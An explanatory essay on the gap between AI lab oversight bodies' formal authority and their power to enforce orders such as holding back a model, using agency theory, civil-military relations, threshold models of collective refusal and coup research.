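# Oversight bodies that can give orders but cannot enforce them at AI labs

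## What does it mean to command an AI lab without being able to enforce the command?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each answers to one or more oversight bodies, which may be a board of directors, a committee of that board, a nonprofit or trust that chooses directors, or a public authority such as a regulator. An oversight body has formal authority over a matter when the law or the company's charter gives it the right to decide. Its enforcement capacity is its ability to carry out and maintain that decision when the people affected resist. A body can have wide formal authority but almost no enforcement capacity, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back in the post within five days. Economists, management writers and students of civil-military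 relations have studied the gap between authority and enforcement for decades, mostly without AI labs in mind.

### One order, from the boardroom to the servers

Suppose a committee of a lab's board concludes that a new model is too dangerous to offer to the public and orders the lab not to release it. Real committees have this power, at least formally. OpenAI (2025) described its board's Safety and Security Committee as able to delay a release until the company has dealt with the safety concerns.

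Directors do not run safety tests, so someone has to tell the committee about a problem before it can give the order. According to the same description, a staff group at OpenAI called the Safety Advisory Group judges how risky a model is and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. If a committee relied on that route alone, it would hear about a danger from the executives who want to ship the product.

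What counts as a release can also be unclear. A preview for a few chosen customers, a small update, or a model that only the lab's staff use might or might not qualify. OpenAI's committee oversees "major" releases, so someone has to decide which releases are major, and that person may well work for the chief executive.

The order goes next to the chief executive, who can obey it, ask for more tests, reopen the argument a week later, or interpret the order so narrowly that a slightly different version of the model falls outside it. It then passes through managers to engineers, who release a model by copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto servers and directing customers' requests there. Directors normally have none of the passwords for these systems, and the servers may belong to a cloud company with its own contract and its own interest in the launch.

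The committee's order is a prohibition, which makes it a little easier to enforce than an order to withdraw a model already on sale. People can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, while a withdrawal requires at least one person with access to the servers to act. But a prohibition holds only if everyone with access complies, so a small group can break it. If that group has put the weights on the internet for anyone to download, punishing them later will not undo the release.

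Suppose the chief executive releases the model anyway. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it then has to find a replacement whom the staff will follow. Investors who dislike the outcome can replace the directors if they hold enough votes.

### Who may order what

In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. Anthropic described this arrangement in 2023 to explain why it wanted a different one. The shareholders' powers over directors, and the shares that directors often receive as part of their pay, push a board towards the shareholders' financial interests.

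Shareholders vote on directors and on a few fundamental matters such as mergers, but do not normally give orders about products. The board can order the company to hold a model back, and can dismiss a chief executive who disobeys. The chief executive can give the staff the same order, and is the only one of the three who normally instructs them.

A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose most of the board. It may be a founder, a parent company, a nonprofit or a trust, and it need not own most of the company, because a company can issue classes of shares with different voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's plan for selling shares to the public involves five classes of common stock, only one of which investors can buy.

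The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal name as "Anthropic, PBC". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The directors have a legal defense if a shareholder complains that they held back a profitable model, but the public has no vote and no right to sue. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that this legal form lets directors weigh public interests without making them accountable to the public.

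Two labs have tried to solve this problem in different ways. OpenAI has a nonprofit above the business. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security, and the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The group writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the 2023 design, it has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority, and they receive notice of certain major corporate actions. To keep a model off the market, they would have to work through the directors, which may be too slow to stop an imminent launch.

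Regulators are outside the company and can order only what a statute allows, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting an incident or paying a fine. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The lab's own chief executive and engineers still have to carry out a regulator's order.

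### How a board can decide everything and control little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's example of a company, shareholders have little control over the board, executives may dominate the board, and those executives approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny.

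Their explanation is information. A principal (the party that gives a task, say a board) and an agent (the party that carries it out, with interests of its own, say the management) choose one project from several, or none. At the start neither knows what the projects are worth. The principal puts some effort into finding out and succeeds with probability $E$; the agent succeeds with probability $e$. A principal who knows the payoffs picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts, because on average it still brings her $\alpha B$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. With $g(E)$ as the cost of her effort, she can expect

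$$U = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

In the middle case, the board is a rubber stamp. It has formal authority over every release decision, but it defers to management on those it doesn't understand. Suppose, for illustration, that the board understands one decision in five and managers understand nine in ten. Management's preference then settles 72 per cent of decisions and the board's own preference settles 20 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, nobody knows enough to go ahead.

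The same expression shows why a board might let this happen. The principal's gain from a slightly better chance of knowing is $B(1-\alpha e)$, which shrinks as the agent becomes more competent and more like-minded. Directors who trust their chief executive therefore have the least reason to check, though their trust may be misplaced. Checking also discourages the agent, because the more the principal knows, the more often she will overrule him and the less effort he will put into finding good projects.

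Aghion and Tirole list several things that move real authority to subordinates while formal authority stays where it was. One is overload, since a principal with too many matters to decide learns little about each. Another is urgency; they note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A safety committee that receives the test results on the eve of a launch would be in a similar position. Control also weakens when several superiors share the right to intervene and must all agree.

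Applied to AI labs, Aghion and Tirole's model overstates a board's power in one respect. In the model, a principal who knows enough can always overrule the agent, and the agent complies. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of the basic version because no decision in it makes either party expect a loss. They note that quitting becomes relevant when the principal's preferred project could leave the agent much worse off. An order to hold back an AI model looks like such a case. Staff who own shares could lose a lot of money, and rival labs would be glad to hire them.

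### Barnard: the person who receives the order decides

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. Walsh and Brady, in *Chester Barnard revisited*, quote his surprise at "how generally orders are disobeyed", even in the best organisations.

Barnard thought that people accept an order when they understand it, are able to carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests as a whole. Engineers told not to release a model will understand the order and can comply by doing nothing. It is less certain that they will believe it fits the lab's purpose and their own interests. In a company that has always shipped its models, the order looks contrary to what the staff have been working towards, and Barnard warned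 that people carry out such orders badly or not at all unless somebody explains why the conflict is only apparent. Staff who joined because they worry about dangerous AI may see the same order as exactly what the lab is for.

He also described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person follows without question. The more the rewards of the job outweigh its burdens, the wider the zone. An engineer with good alternatives to her job presumably has a narrow one.

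Critics have complained that Barnard's account has power running only from the bottom up, when leaders do sometimes compel people. They are partly right, since an engineer who loses her job also loses her access to the servers, whatever she thinks of the order. But that depends on a colleague obeying an order to switch off her access. Walsh and Brady show that Barnard himself came to regard the stress on authority as the great weakness of his book. He now put responsibility first, holding that organisations run mostly on commitments people have accepted and that authority grows out of those commitments. If he was right, a board gains more from a head of engineering who has already accepted the duty to stop a launch than from another clause in the charter.

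### Five conditions

An order can fail through ignorance or refusal, or because of how a company is structured. These failures suggest five conditions an oversight body must meet for its orders to hold. The list is a working tool, not a theory from any of these sources, though *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list for AI labs: information, authority, independence and time.

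1. The body learns of the problem. A committee that hears about a failed safety test after the launch could not have prevented the launch. Management can also rearrange who does the looking: in August 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, OpenAI dissolved the team that watched for catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

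2. It has the legal power to act. A committee with a say over public releases may have none over a model that the lab runs only for its own research.

3. It commands the people or things that carry out its order. A board meets this condition if the engineers who run the servers would side with it against the chief executive, or if nobody can load the weights without a key that a director holds.

4. It can afford to punish refusal. A board may have every right to dismiss several hundred engineers who ignored it, and no working company the next morning.

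5. Those it oversees cannot remove it or strip it of its powers. Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Strength on one condition can sometimes make up for weakness on another. A board that holds the key to the weights has less need to punish people, because they can do less to defy it. Weakness on one condition can also undermine another. If the staff can see that the board could not survive their leaving, they may ignore an order from the start, and the board, knowing this, may never give it.

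### Why armies are a useful comparison

Governments have long had this problem with their armed forces. Under civilian control, elected or appointed civilians give orders to officers who know more about war and have the weapons. Directors and regulators are in a similar position with a lab, whose staff understand the models and operate the machines that run them. If officers or lab staff refuse an order, the overseers cannot simply do the job themselves. Political scientists have therefore had to find explanations for obedience other than superior force. Peter Feaver, for example, treats officers as agents who may work or shirk.

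A lab board's position is only partly like that of a government commanding an army. Barnard observed that an employee can escape all authority by quitting, which a soldier cannot do. Lab staff also cannot arrest the board, and a court will uphold the directors' legal rights against staff. A board therefore has to fear mass resignation rather than a coup. The two cases are most alike when resistance is milder, since officers and engineers can both delay, report selectively or comply half-heartedly while staying in their jobs.

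## Why do armies obey civilians who could not defeat them?

An army strong enough to beat a foreign invader can usually beat its own government too. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the difficulty of having armed forces "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" but obedient enough to do nothing else. A government could keep its army weak, but then it might lose the next war. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) traces the worry to Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates wants the city's guardians to resemble well-bred guard dogs, dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends.

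When civilian control fails in an established democracy, the failure is usually milder than a coup. The United States has never had a coup, but Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, think civilian control also fails when officers get the policy they prefer against the wishes of the civilians in charge. Scholars disagree about what stops officers from doing this more often.

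### Huntington's bargain

Samuel Huntington gave the classic answer in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He thought a government should make its officers as professional as possible, meaning that they have their own expertise, a responsibility to society and a sense of belonging to one body. Civilians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy. Officers stay out of politics, and in exchange civilians leave them alone within their own field. Huntington called this objective control, and expected professional officers to obey whichever civilians legitimately held power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) calls objective control the dominant model in the United States.

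The bargain is attractive because it seems to let a country have both a strong army and a safe government. Officers who run their own affairs get better at fighting. They belong to no party, so they have no reason to resist a change of government, and they have little reason to meddle in politics if civilians stay out of their work. Huntington contrasted this with subjective control, which draws officers into politics and which he expected to make an army fight worse. Owens wrote in 2003 that American officers held as an article of faith that civilian meddling had lost the Vietnam War.

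An AI lab could try a version of this. The board would leave research methods and engineering to the staff, and the staff would accept that the board decides whether to release a model. This would probably work best if researchers already saw themselves as members of a profession with duties to the public, as doctors do.

Huntington's argument may be circular. He says professional officers obey civilians, but he defines professionalism partly as willingness to obey. *Agency Theory*, a paper on whether Feaver's ideas suit African armies, raises this objection and suggests a way out: officers obey because they get autonomy in return. That would make autonomy an incentive, which brings Huntington close to Feaver. The paper also quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who wrote that objective control may keep soldiers out of politics but also reduces civilian control over military affairs. A lab's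 board would run the same risk if it left every technical matter to the staff, because after a few years most decisions about releases could be treated as technical.

There is also historical evidence against the bargain. Owens reports that Eliot Cohen showed in *Supreme Command* that Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered extensively with their generals' operations, and they won their wars. Huntington had also warned that the United States could not maintain the armed forces it needed for the Cold War unless American society became more conservative. Feaver pointed out that society became less conservative, with the civil rights movement and a large expansion of individual rights, and the country still came through the Cold War.

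### Janowitz: soldiers who want what society wants

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that military and political questions could be separated. He argued that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were becoming "constabulary forces" that could not avoid politics. Their officers had to be politically aware and absorb many of the values of the society they served. They would then submit to civilians because they wanted much the same things. Janowitz also thought that bureaucracy and dependence on technology were reducing officers' independence.

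This answer does not depend on the clean division of labour that Huntington's bargain requires. An officer without clear orders in an unforeseen situation can still ask what the country would want. Labs rely on something similar when they recruit people who believe in a stated mission. This may suit them better than Huntington's bargain, because whether a model is safe enough to release is both a technical and a political question.

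Shared values help less when officers and the government disagree about a particular decision. An officer can share all the values of a democratic society and still think the president is making a mistake in Bosnia. Feaver complained that Janowitz's followers offered no real alternative to Huntington's account of how civilians control soldiers from day to day. He thought Huntington and Janowitz both relied too heavily on professionalism.

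### Feaver: watching, shirking and punishing

*Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats civilians as a principal and the armed forces as their agent. When officers decide whether to obey, they consider whether civilians would notice disobedience and respond to it.

Shirking, in this theory, means failing to do what civilians want, so a general who works day and night for a policy that the president has rejected is shirking. In *Agency Theory*, Feaver proposes that civilians want soldiers to do what they were asked, competently and with full effort. Civilians also want to make the important decisions themselves, to choose which decisions they leave to officers, and to have officers avoid anything that weakens civilian rule in the long run. An army could therefore win a war and still have shirked. Feaver holds that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong", though he accepts that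 officers often know more about war.

Officers prefer policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle. They also want civilians to interfere less, and they care about honour, which includes a duty to obey.

Officers who dislike a policy can usually resist it without refusing an order. Sulmasy and Yoo list methods such as leaking to the press, carrying out orders slowly, and inflating estimates of how many troops are needed. Officers can also limit civilians' choices in advance. In Feaver's example, the army reorganised itself after Vietnam to depend more on reservists, so that no president could fight a sizeable war without calling them up and, people assumed, first winning public support. When a president and Congress both give orders, officers who lose with one can also appeal to the other. Deborah Avant argues that British civilians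 control their army better because Britain's parliamentary system merges the executive and the legislature. Staff at an AI lab who dislike a board's decision might similarly appeal to the chief executive or the investors.

In Feaver's account, civilians move first by deciding how closely to watch the military. He describes six tools, listed here with possible counterparts at an AI lab. The counterparts are not from Feaver.

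| Tool | In the armed forces | Possible counterpart at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow delegation | Civilians set strategy and rules of engagement | The board writes the criteria for release itself |
| Incentives | Officers who comply get lighter supervision | Teams with a clean record need fewer approvals |
| Selection | Civilians influence who joins and who rises | The board picks the heads of safety and security |
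| "Fire alarms" | The press, think tanks and rival services report problems | Journalists, outside testers and rival teams do |
| "Police patrols" | Audits, hearings and compulsory reports | Audits of test results and server logs |
| Taking authority back | Another agency gets the task, or civilians direct it closely | The board takes over decisions on deployment |

Monitoring takes money and attention, and too much of it can make the work worse. Civilians who think officers share their aims will do little of it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Better technology makes monitoring easier but does not end the contest between civilians and officers. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as officers see their autonomy disappearing, they bargain tacitly over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis. An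 engineering team whose every action is logged might likewise bargain over deadlines and computing power.

Officers then choose whether to work or shirk, and civilians who discover shirking choose whether to punish it. Feaver differs from the economists mainly in this last step. Their models of employers and employees tend to assume that employers can punish shirking, but attempts to punish soldiers have sometimes set off coups. Even a government with no fear of a coup may decide that dismissing a popular general would do it too much political harm.

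The punishments he lists include closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement (sometimes at a lower rank, with a smaller pension) and military justice, which can mean prison. Informal punishments range from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges. A lab's board can also monitor people more closely, cut a team's budget and dismiss people, but it cannot imprison an engineer for disobeying.

### When does obedience pay?

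Feaver also formalized the argument. As Sulmasy and Yoo explain his model, the armed forces follow civilian policy when they gain more from doing so than they would from pursuing their own preferences, minus the expected harm from punishment. That expected harm is the chance that civilians discover the shirking, times the chance that they punish it, times the damage the punishment does.

A simplified version fits on one line. Let $d$ be the chance of detection, $r$ the chance of punishment once detected, $c$ the cost of the punishment to the agent and $g$ what the agent gains by disobeying. The agent complies when

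$$d \times r \times c > g.$$

This notation is not Feaver's, and the line leaves out how civilians decide what to monitor and whom to punish. The numbers that follow are invented and use arbitrary units.

Suppose the agent would gain 10 by disobeying. The principal detects disobedience four times in five ($d = 0.8$) and punishes half of what it detects ($r = 0.5$), and the agent loses 40 when punished. The expected loss from disobeying is $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 40 = 16$, which is more than 10, so the agent complies.

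If the agent comes to think that the principal is weak and will punish only one detected case in five, the expected punishment falls to 6.4 and the agent disobeys. Closer monitoring will not fix this, because detecting every case would raise the expected punishment only to 8.

A good outside option weakens deterrence even more. If a rival company would hire the agent tomorrow on similar terms, the agent might lose only 5 from dismissal instead of 40. Even if detection and punishment are certain, the agent then expects to lose 5 and gain 10, and so disobeys. When the worst available punishment is smaller than the gain from disobeying, closer monitoring and greater willingness to punish don't help. The principal has to increase the punishment, reduce the gain, or make disobedience physically difficult, as governments do with locks on nuclear weapons.

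This case matters most for AI labs. An army officer has few other employers for the same skills and may lose a pension or go to prison. A sought-after AI engineer who loses a job may lose little except unvested shares. Demand for such engineers also makes them hard to replace, so a board will hesitate to dismiss them. That demand can therefore lower $r$ as well as $c$. If people refuse together instead of one at a time, $r$ falls further.

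Huntington's and Janowitz's explanations also fit this line. The shared values Janowitz describes make $g$ smaller, because an agent who agrees with an order gains little by defying it. The autonomy Huntington describes is a reward that a disobedient officer stands to lose, so it is part of $c$.

### MacArthur and Powell

Feaver tested his theory mainly on the American record since the Second World War. During the Cold War, officers and civilians often wanted different things, but officers mostly did what civilians wanted. In Owens's summary, Feaver explains this by saying that close monitoring was fairly easy and that officers expected to be punished if they didn't comply. One dismissal did a lot to create that expectation.

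General Douglas MacArthur, a hero of the Second World War, commanded the United Nations forces in Korea. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, in June 1950 he had authority to bomb targets south of the 38th parallel but ordered raids north of it before asking for permission. After China entered the war, he publicly opposed President Truman's decision to fight for limited aims, and Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951. MacArthur came home to cheering crowds and addressed both houses of Congress. Truman had been able to dismiss him despite being unpopular himself, which gave other officers reason to take the threat of dismissal seriously.

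In the 1990s officers resisted more, although civilians had better means of watching them. Sulmasy and Yoo note that officials in Washington could follow operations as they happened, and that in Kosovo civilians even picked bombing targets. As in the second numerical case above, monitoring did not produce obedience because officers no longer expected punishment. They distrusted President Clinton, partly because of questions about whether he had dodged the Vietnam draft, and doubted that he was in a position to punish them. A 1986 law had also strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. General Colin Powell, who held the post, was popular and politically skilled.

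In 1992, while politicians were still debating whether to intervene in Bosnia, Powell argued against it in a newspaper interview and an article under his own name. When Clinton planned to let gay men and lesbians serve openly, Powell implied in November 1992 that he would resign over the plan, according to The Daily Beast's *When the Pentagon Top Brass Said No to the President*. Sulmasy and Yoo report that the Joint Chiefs then told Clinton they strongly opposed it, officers lobbied Congress to put the existing ban into law, retired colleagues criticised the plan in public, and the press received leaks about mass resignations. Within a few months Clinton settled for "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", which fell well short of his proposal, and Powell kept his job.

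*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compared the two cases and found two influences on when civilians punish: how much the issue matters to the civilian leader, and whether the armed forces support the punishment. The second suggests that a president needs the cooperation of some officers to punish another. Clinton would have had to punish Powell while the rest of the Joint Chiefs sided with Powell. A board considering dismissing its chief executive would benefit from first finding out whether the other senior executives would support the dismissal.

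Two cases are limited evidence, and Bessner and Lorber drew their explanation from the same two cases it is meant to explain. They chose both because they saw little doubt that the generals had been insubordinate. That is easy to accept for MacArthur but harder for Powell. In November 1992 Clinton had won the election but had not taken office, so Powell had no order from him to disobey. Sulmasy and Yoo themselves accept that an adviser who persuades the principal may not have shirked at all. The leaks and lobbying look more like shirking than the advice does.

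The theory's variables are also hard to measure. Owens writes that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s and, a few paragraphs later, that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. If observers can disagree this much about $d$, which leaves traces in meetings and reports, they will find it even harder to agree on $r$, which exists mostly in officers' heads. A researcher may be tempted to infer from officers' shirking that they expected no punishment.

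In *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999), Michael Desch argues instead that control depends on the threats a country faces, and that it weakened in both the United States and Russia when the Cold War ended. By his count, American civilians prevailed in 59 of 62 disputes with the armed forces between 1938 and the end of the 1980s, but in only 5 of 12 in the 1990s. Those figures fit Feaver's account as well as Desch's. The Soviet threat vanished within a few years of Powell's rise and Clinton's election, so we cannot tell from the American record alone which of these changes mattered most. Sulmasy and Yoo side with Feaver, arguing that an outside threat shapes what civilians and officers want but does not determine whether officers will resist.

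### Soldiers who serve for pay

Feaver's model includes money, but Yagil Levy has looked more closely at how recruiting with money affects civilian control. In *From Republican to Market Control over the Armed Forces*, Levy (2009) distinguishes symbolic rewards, such as honour and the standing of a full citizen, from material ones, such as wages, bonuses and help with university fees.

Mass conscript armies relied mostly on symbolic rewards and drew in the sons of the middle class, which gave the soldiers' families and friends a stake in what the army did. These civilians protested, bargained with the government over the terms of service and passed on what soldiers told them, as happened over the Vietnam War. Levy calls this republican control. From the 1970s, most Western countries phased out conscription and hired volunteers, more of whom came from poorer families. The middle class now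 contributed through taxes rather than military service, and it watched the cost. Under this arrangement, which Levy calls market control, the armed forces have more freedom in how they use force but less money.

Levy also argues that hired soldiers protest less. Soldiers resisted the Vietnam War by legal and illegal means. By January 2008, about 2,000 soldiers had signed an appeal to Congress for withdrawal from Iraq, and their movement stayed largely within military law. He thinks that generous bonuses let the US Army meet its recruitment targets from 2006, and that the pressure to leave Iraq might have grown without them.

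Levy attributes the quiet partly to who enlisted. He notes that people with a good alternative outside an organisation are more likely to react strongly when it disappoints them, and that soldiers from poorer groups have fewer alternatives. AI engineers work for pay, as his volunteers did, but they are much more like the people who stopped enlisting when they found something better, so good pay is not a reason to conclude that they will obey.

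Levy's argument is mainly conceptual and is based on the United States, which he regards as a forerunner more than a typical case. It concerns enlisted soldiers, whereas Feaver's evidence is mostly about generals. A lab's board has to worry about the equivalents of both.

### What the calculation leaves out

Most officers obey most orders without working out the odds of punishment. Critics of agency theory think this is the main thing to explain, and that a theory based on detection and punishment fails to explain it. Feaver replies in *Armed servants* that the theory already counts honour among the things officers want. An officer who would be ashamed to undermine the president gains less by doing so, and if the shame is strong enough, the gain $g$ falls below zero and no threat of punishment is needed.

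That reply preserves the inequality, but if an analyst can give honour whatever weight makes the sum come out right, the inequality will fit any act of obedience after the event. Feaver makes a larger concession when he writes that "the power to punish rests on a normative foundation", namely that soldiers are willing to accept punishment. A president who dismisses a general must rely on other soldiers if the general has to be removed by force, and a board that dismisses an engineer depends on the engineer's colleagues in the same way.

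For this reason Feaver confines the theory to countries where the armed forces already regard themselves as servants of the civilians. *Agency Theory* argues instead that civilians with a disloyal army can rely on outsiders to punish it. It cites the 1998 intervention in Lesotho by the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, after a suspected coup. It acknowledges that the African Union's action against Mauritania after the 2005 coup did not reverse that coup. Similarly, a lab's board that is too weak to punish its own staff might get help from a court or a regulator.

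Other critics accept the principal-agent framework but think Feaver treats the military as too uniform an agent. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that the four American armed services have different cultures and that each interprets vague policies in its own way. It also extends the analysis to the earlier stage when officers advise civilians, since they are then bargaining over orders they will later have to carry out. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a review of Donnithorne's book on the same subject, calls the book's critique of Feaver sharp and insightful. If these critics are right, some of what civilians take for shirking is an honest reading of an ambiguous order. A lab's product and safety teams could also honestly disagree about whether an update counts as a "major" release, and clarifying the order would do more good than punishing either team.

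Feaver has since moved some way towards his critics. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He writes that thirty years of American experience show how much depends on norms, and he wants future scholars to work on strengthening those that build trust between officers and civilians. It is less clear what they should strengthen. In *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, Maurer (2026) complains that scholars agree that such norms exist, matter and are eroding, but have not asked what makes something a norm.

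Feaver thinks the most important norm, and the hardest on officers, is that civilians have the right to be wrong. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* explains that the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the armed forces, so civilians are "still rightfully in charge" when they know less. Officers can accept this reasoning even when they think an order foolish. A lab's directors have no such claim, because the public did not elect them and their authority comes from a charter and company law. Engineers who believe that the board has misunderstood a model may see no reason to grant it the right to be wrong, and the board will have trouble compelling them with penalties if they can find equally good jobs elsewhere.

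## When does refusal spread until an order collapses?

A government can dismiss one disobedient general and carry on. If forty generals refuse the same order, dismissing them all may leave the army without leaders, and the generals know it. The inequality drawn from Feaver's theory treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but that chance falls as more people refuse, because each further dismissal usually harms the principal more than the last.

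An engineer's risk of losing her job for refusing an order can fall sharply when one more colleague refuses, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose upholding the order is worth 100 to a lab's board. Dismissing one engineer means a loss of 1, because colleagues can cover the work. A second dismissal adds a loss of 2, a third adds 3, and so on as the remaining staff become more stretched, so the total loss from dismissing $n$ people is $n(n+1)/2$. The board will dismiss thirteen engineers, for a loss of 91, but not fourteen, for a loss of 105. An engineer should therefore expect to lose her job if she expects twelve colleagues to refuse with her, but to keep it if she expects thirteen.

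The board could dismiss only the three ringleaders, a loss of 6, and hope that the other eleven go back to work. Refusers who foresee this can promise to leave together if the board punishes any of them. A board that believes them will expect to lose all fourteen if it dismisses the three. But the refusers also have to believe each other, and someone has to sign the promise first.

### A hundred people in a square

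*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models choices in which the costs and benefits of acting depend on how many others act. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also discusses strikes, where he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

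In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot ends after the first person breaks a window, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

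More generally, let $F(x)$ be the share of the group whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r_t$ the share that has joined by time $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the process stops when $F(r) = r$. Evenly spaced thresholds are an artificial case, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a normal distribution around 25. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters crept up to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, it leapt to nearly 100.

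People decide whether to join based on how many others they believe have joined, so changing that belief can have the same effect as changing who is in the crowd. In the second square, a false rumour that two people had already rioted would bring in both people with a threshold of 2, and then everyone else. In the first square, nobody else joins if nobody sees the window break. A public letter with a growing count of signatures, like the one OpenAI's staff produced in November 2023, shows each undecided person how many others have joined.

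People also give some colleagues more weight than others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50 per cent sees 48 people rioting and 52 standing by, so he stays out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and each friend influences him twice as much as a stranger, the rioters' weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins.

Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds, and its extreme sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes act too early, hold back or drop out by chance. This removed most of the unpredictability, because a stray early mover can fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1. Chance could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and the effects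 of chance grew with the size of the group. So a board facing several thousand discontented employees should not count on the lack of a willing first mover to prevent mass refusal.

### Leaving, complaining and staying

People can refuse an order by walking out or by arguing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Managers also listen more to people who could leave, so a threat to resign together is a form of voice that works because exit is possible.

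Hirschman worried that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality go first and the organisation loses its best critics. Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square shows how this could matter at a lab. The engineer most willing to refuse a dangerous launch has a threshold near 0, meaning she would refuse even if almost no one else had. If she resigns quietly in March, she can't refuse in front of her colleagues in June, and those who would have followed her do nothing. A string of individual resignations may therefore leave behind a staff less likely to refuse together.

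### Backing the side that others will back

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). He calls them coordination games, whereas other writers had compared them to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's review, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, quotes him as saying that in these games each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing". Officers want to be on the winning side and do not want to shoot at one another, so they back whichever side they expect most other officers to back. Plotters head for the radio station to try to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.

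A small calculation, which is not Singh's, suggests why an officer's own opinions might count for little. Let $p$ be the chance he gives the rebels of winning, $s$ the difference to him between ending up on the winning and the losing side, and $v$ the value he puts on supporting the rebels for their own sake. Backing the rebels is worth $ps + v$ to him and backing the government $(1-p)s$, so he joins the rebels when

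$$p > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{v}{2s}.$$

In a coup, the losers may face a firing squad, so $s$ is large. With $s = 100$ and $v = 10$, a sympathetic officer wants a 45 per cent chance of victory before he joins. An engineer who backs the losing side in a quarrel between a board and a chief executive risks only her job, so $s$ is smaller. With $s = 20$ and the same $v$, a 25 per cent chance is enough for her. If this is right, opinions should matter more in a lab than in a coup.

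Singh's evidence includes seven coup attempts in Ghana, where he interviewed many of the officers involved. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. He also studied the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts Singh's explanation that Yeltsin's side convinced almost everyone that the army was deserting the plotters, who came to believe it too and called off their attack on the parliament.

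Senior officers should be better at creating such impressions, and their coups do succeed more often. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. Officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and other officers in 29 per cent. Part of this gap may exist because a general with a good job waits for better odds than a desperate captain does. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so success rates measure how much risk plotters will accept and give no information about the governments they attack.

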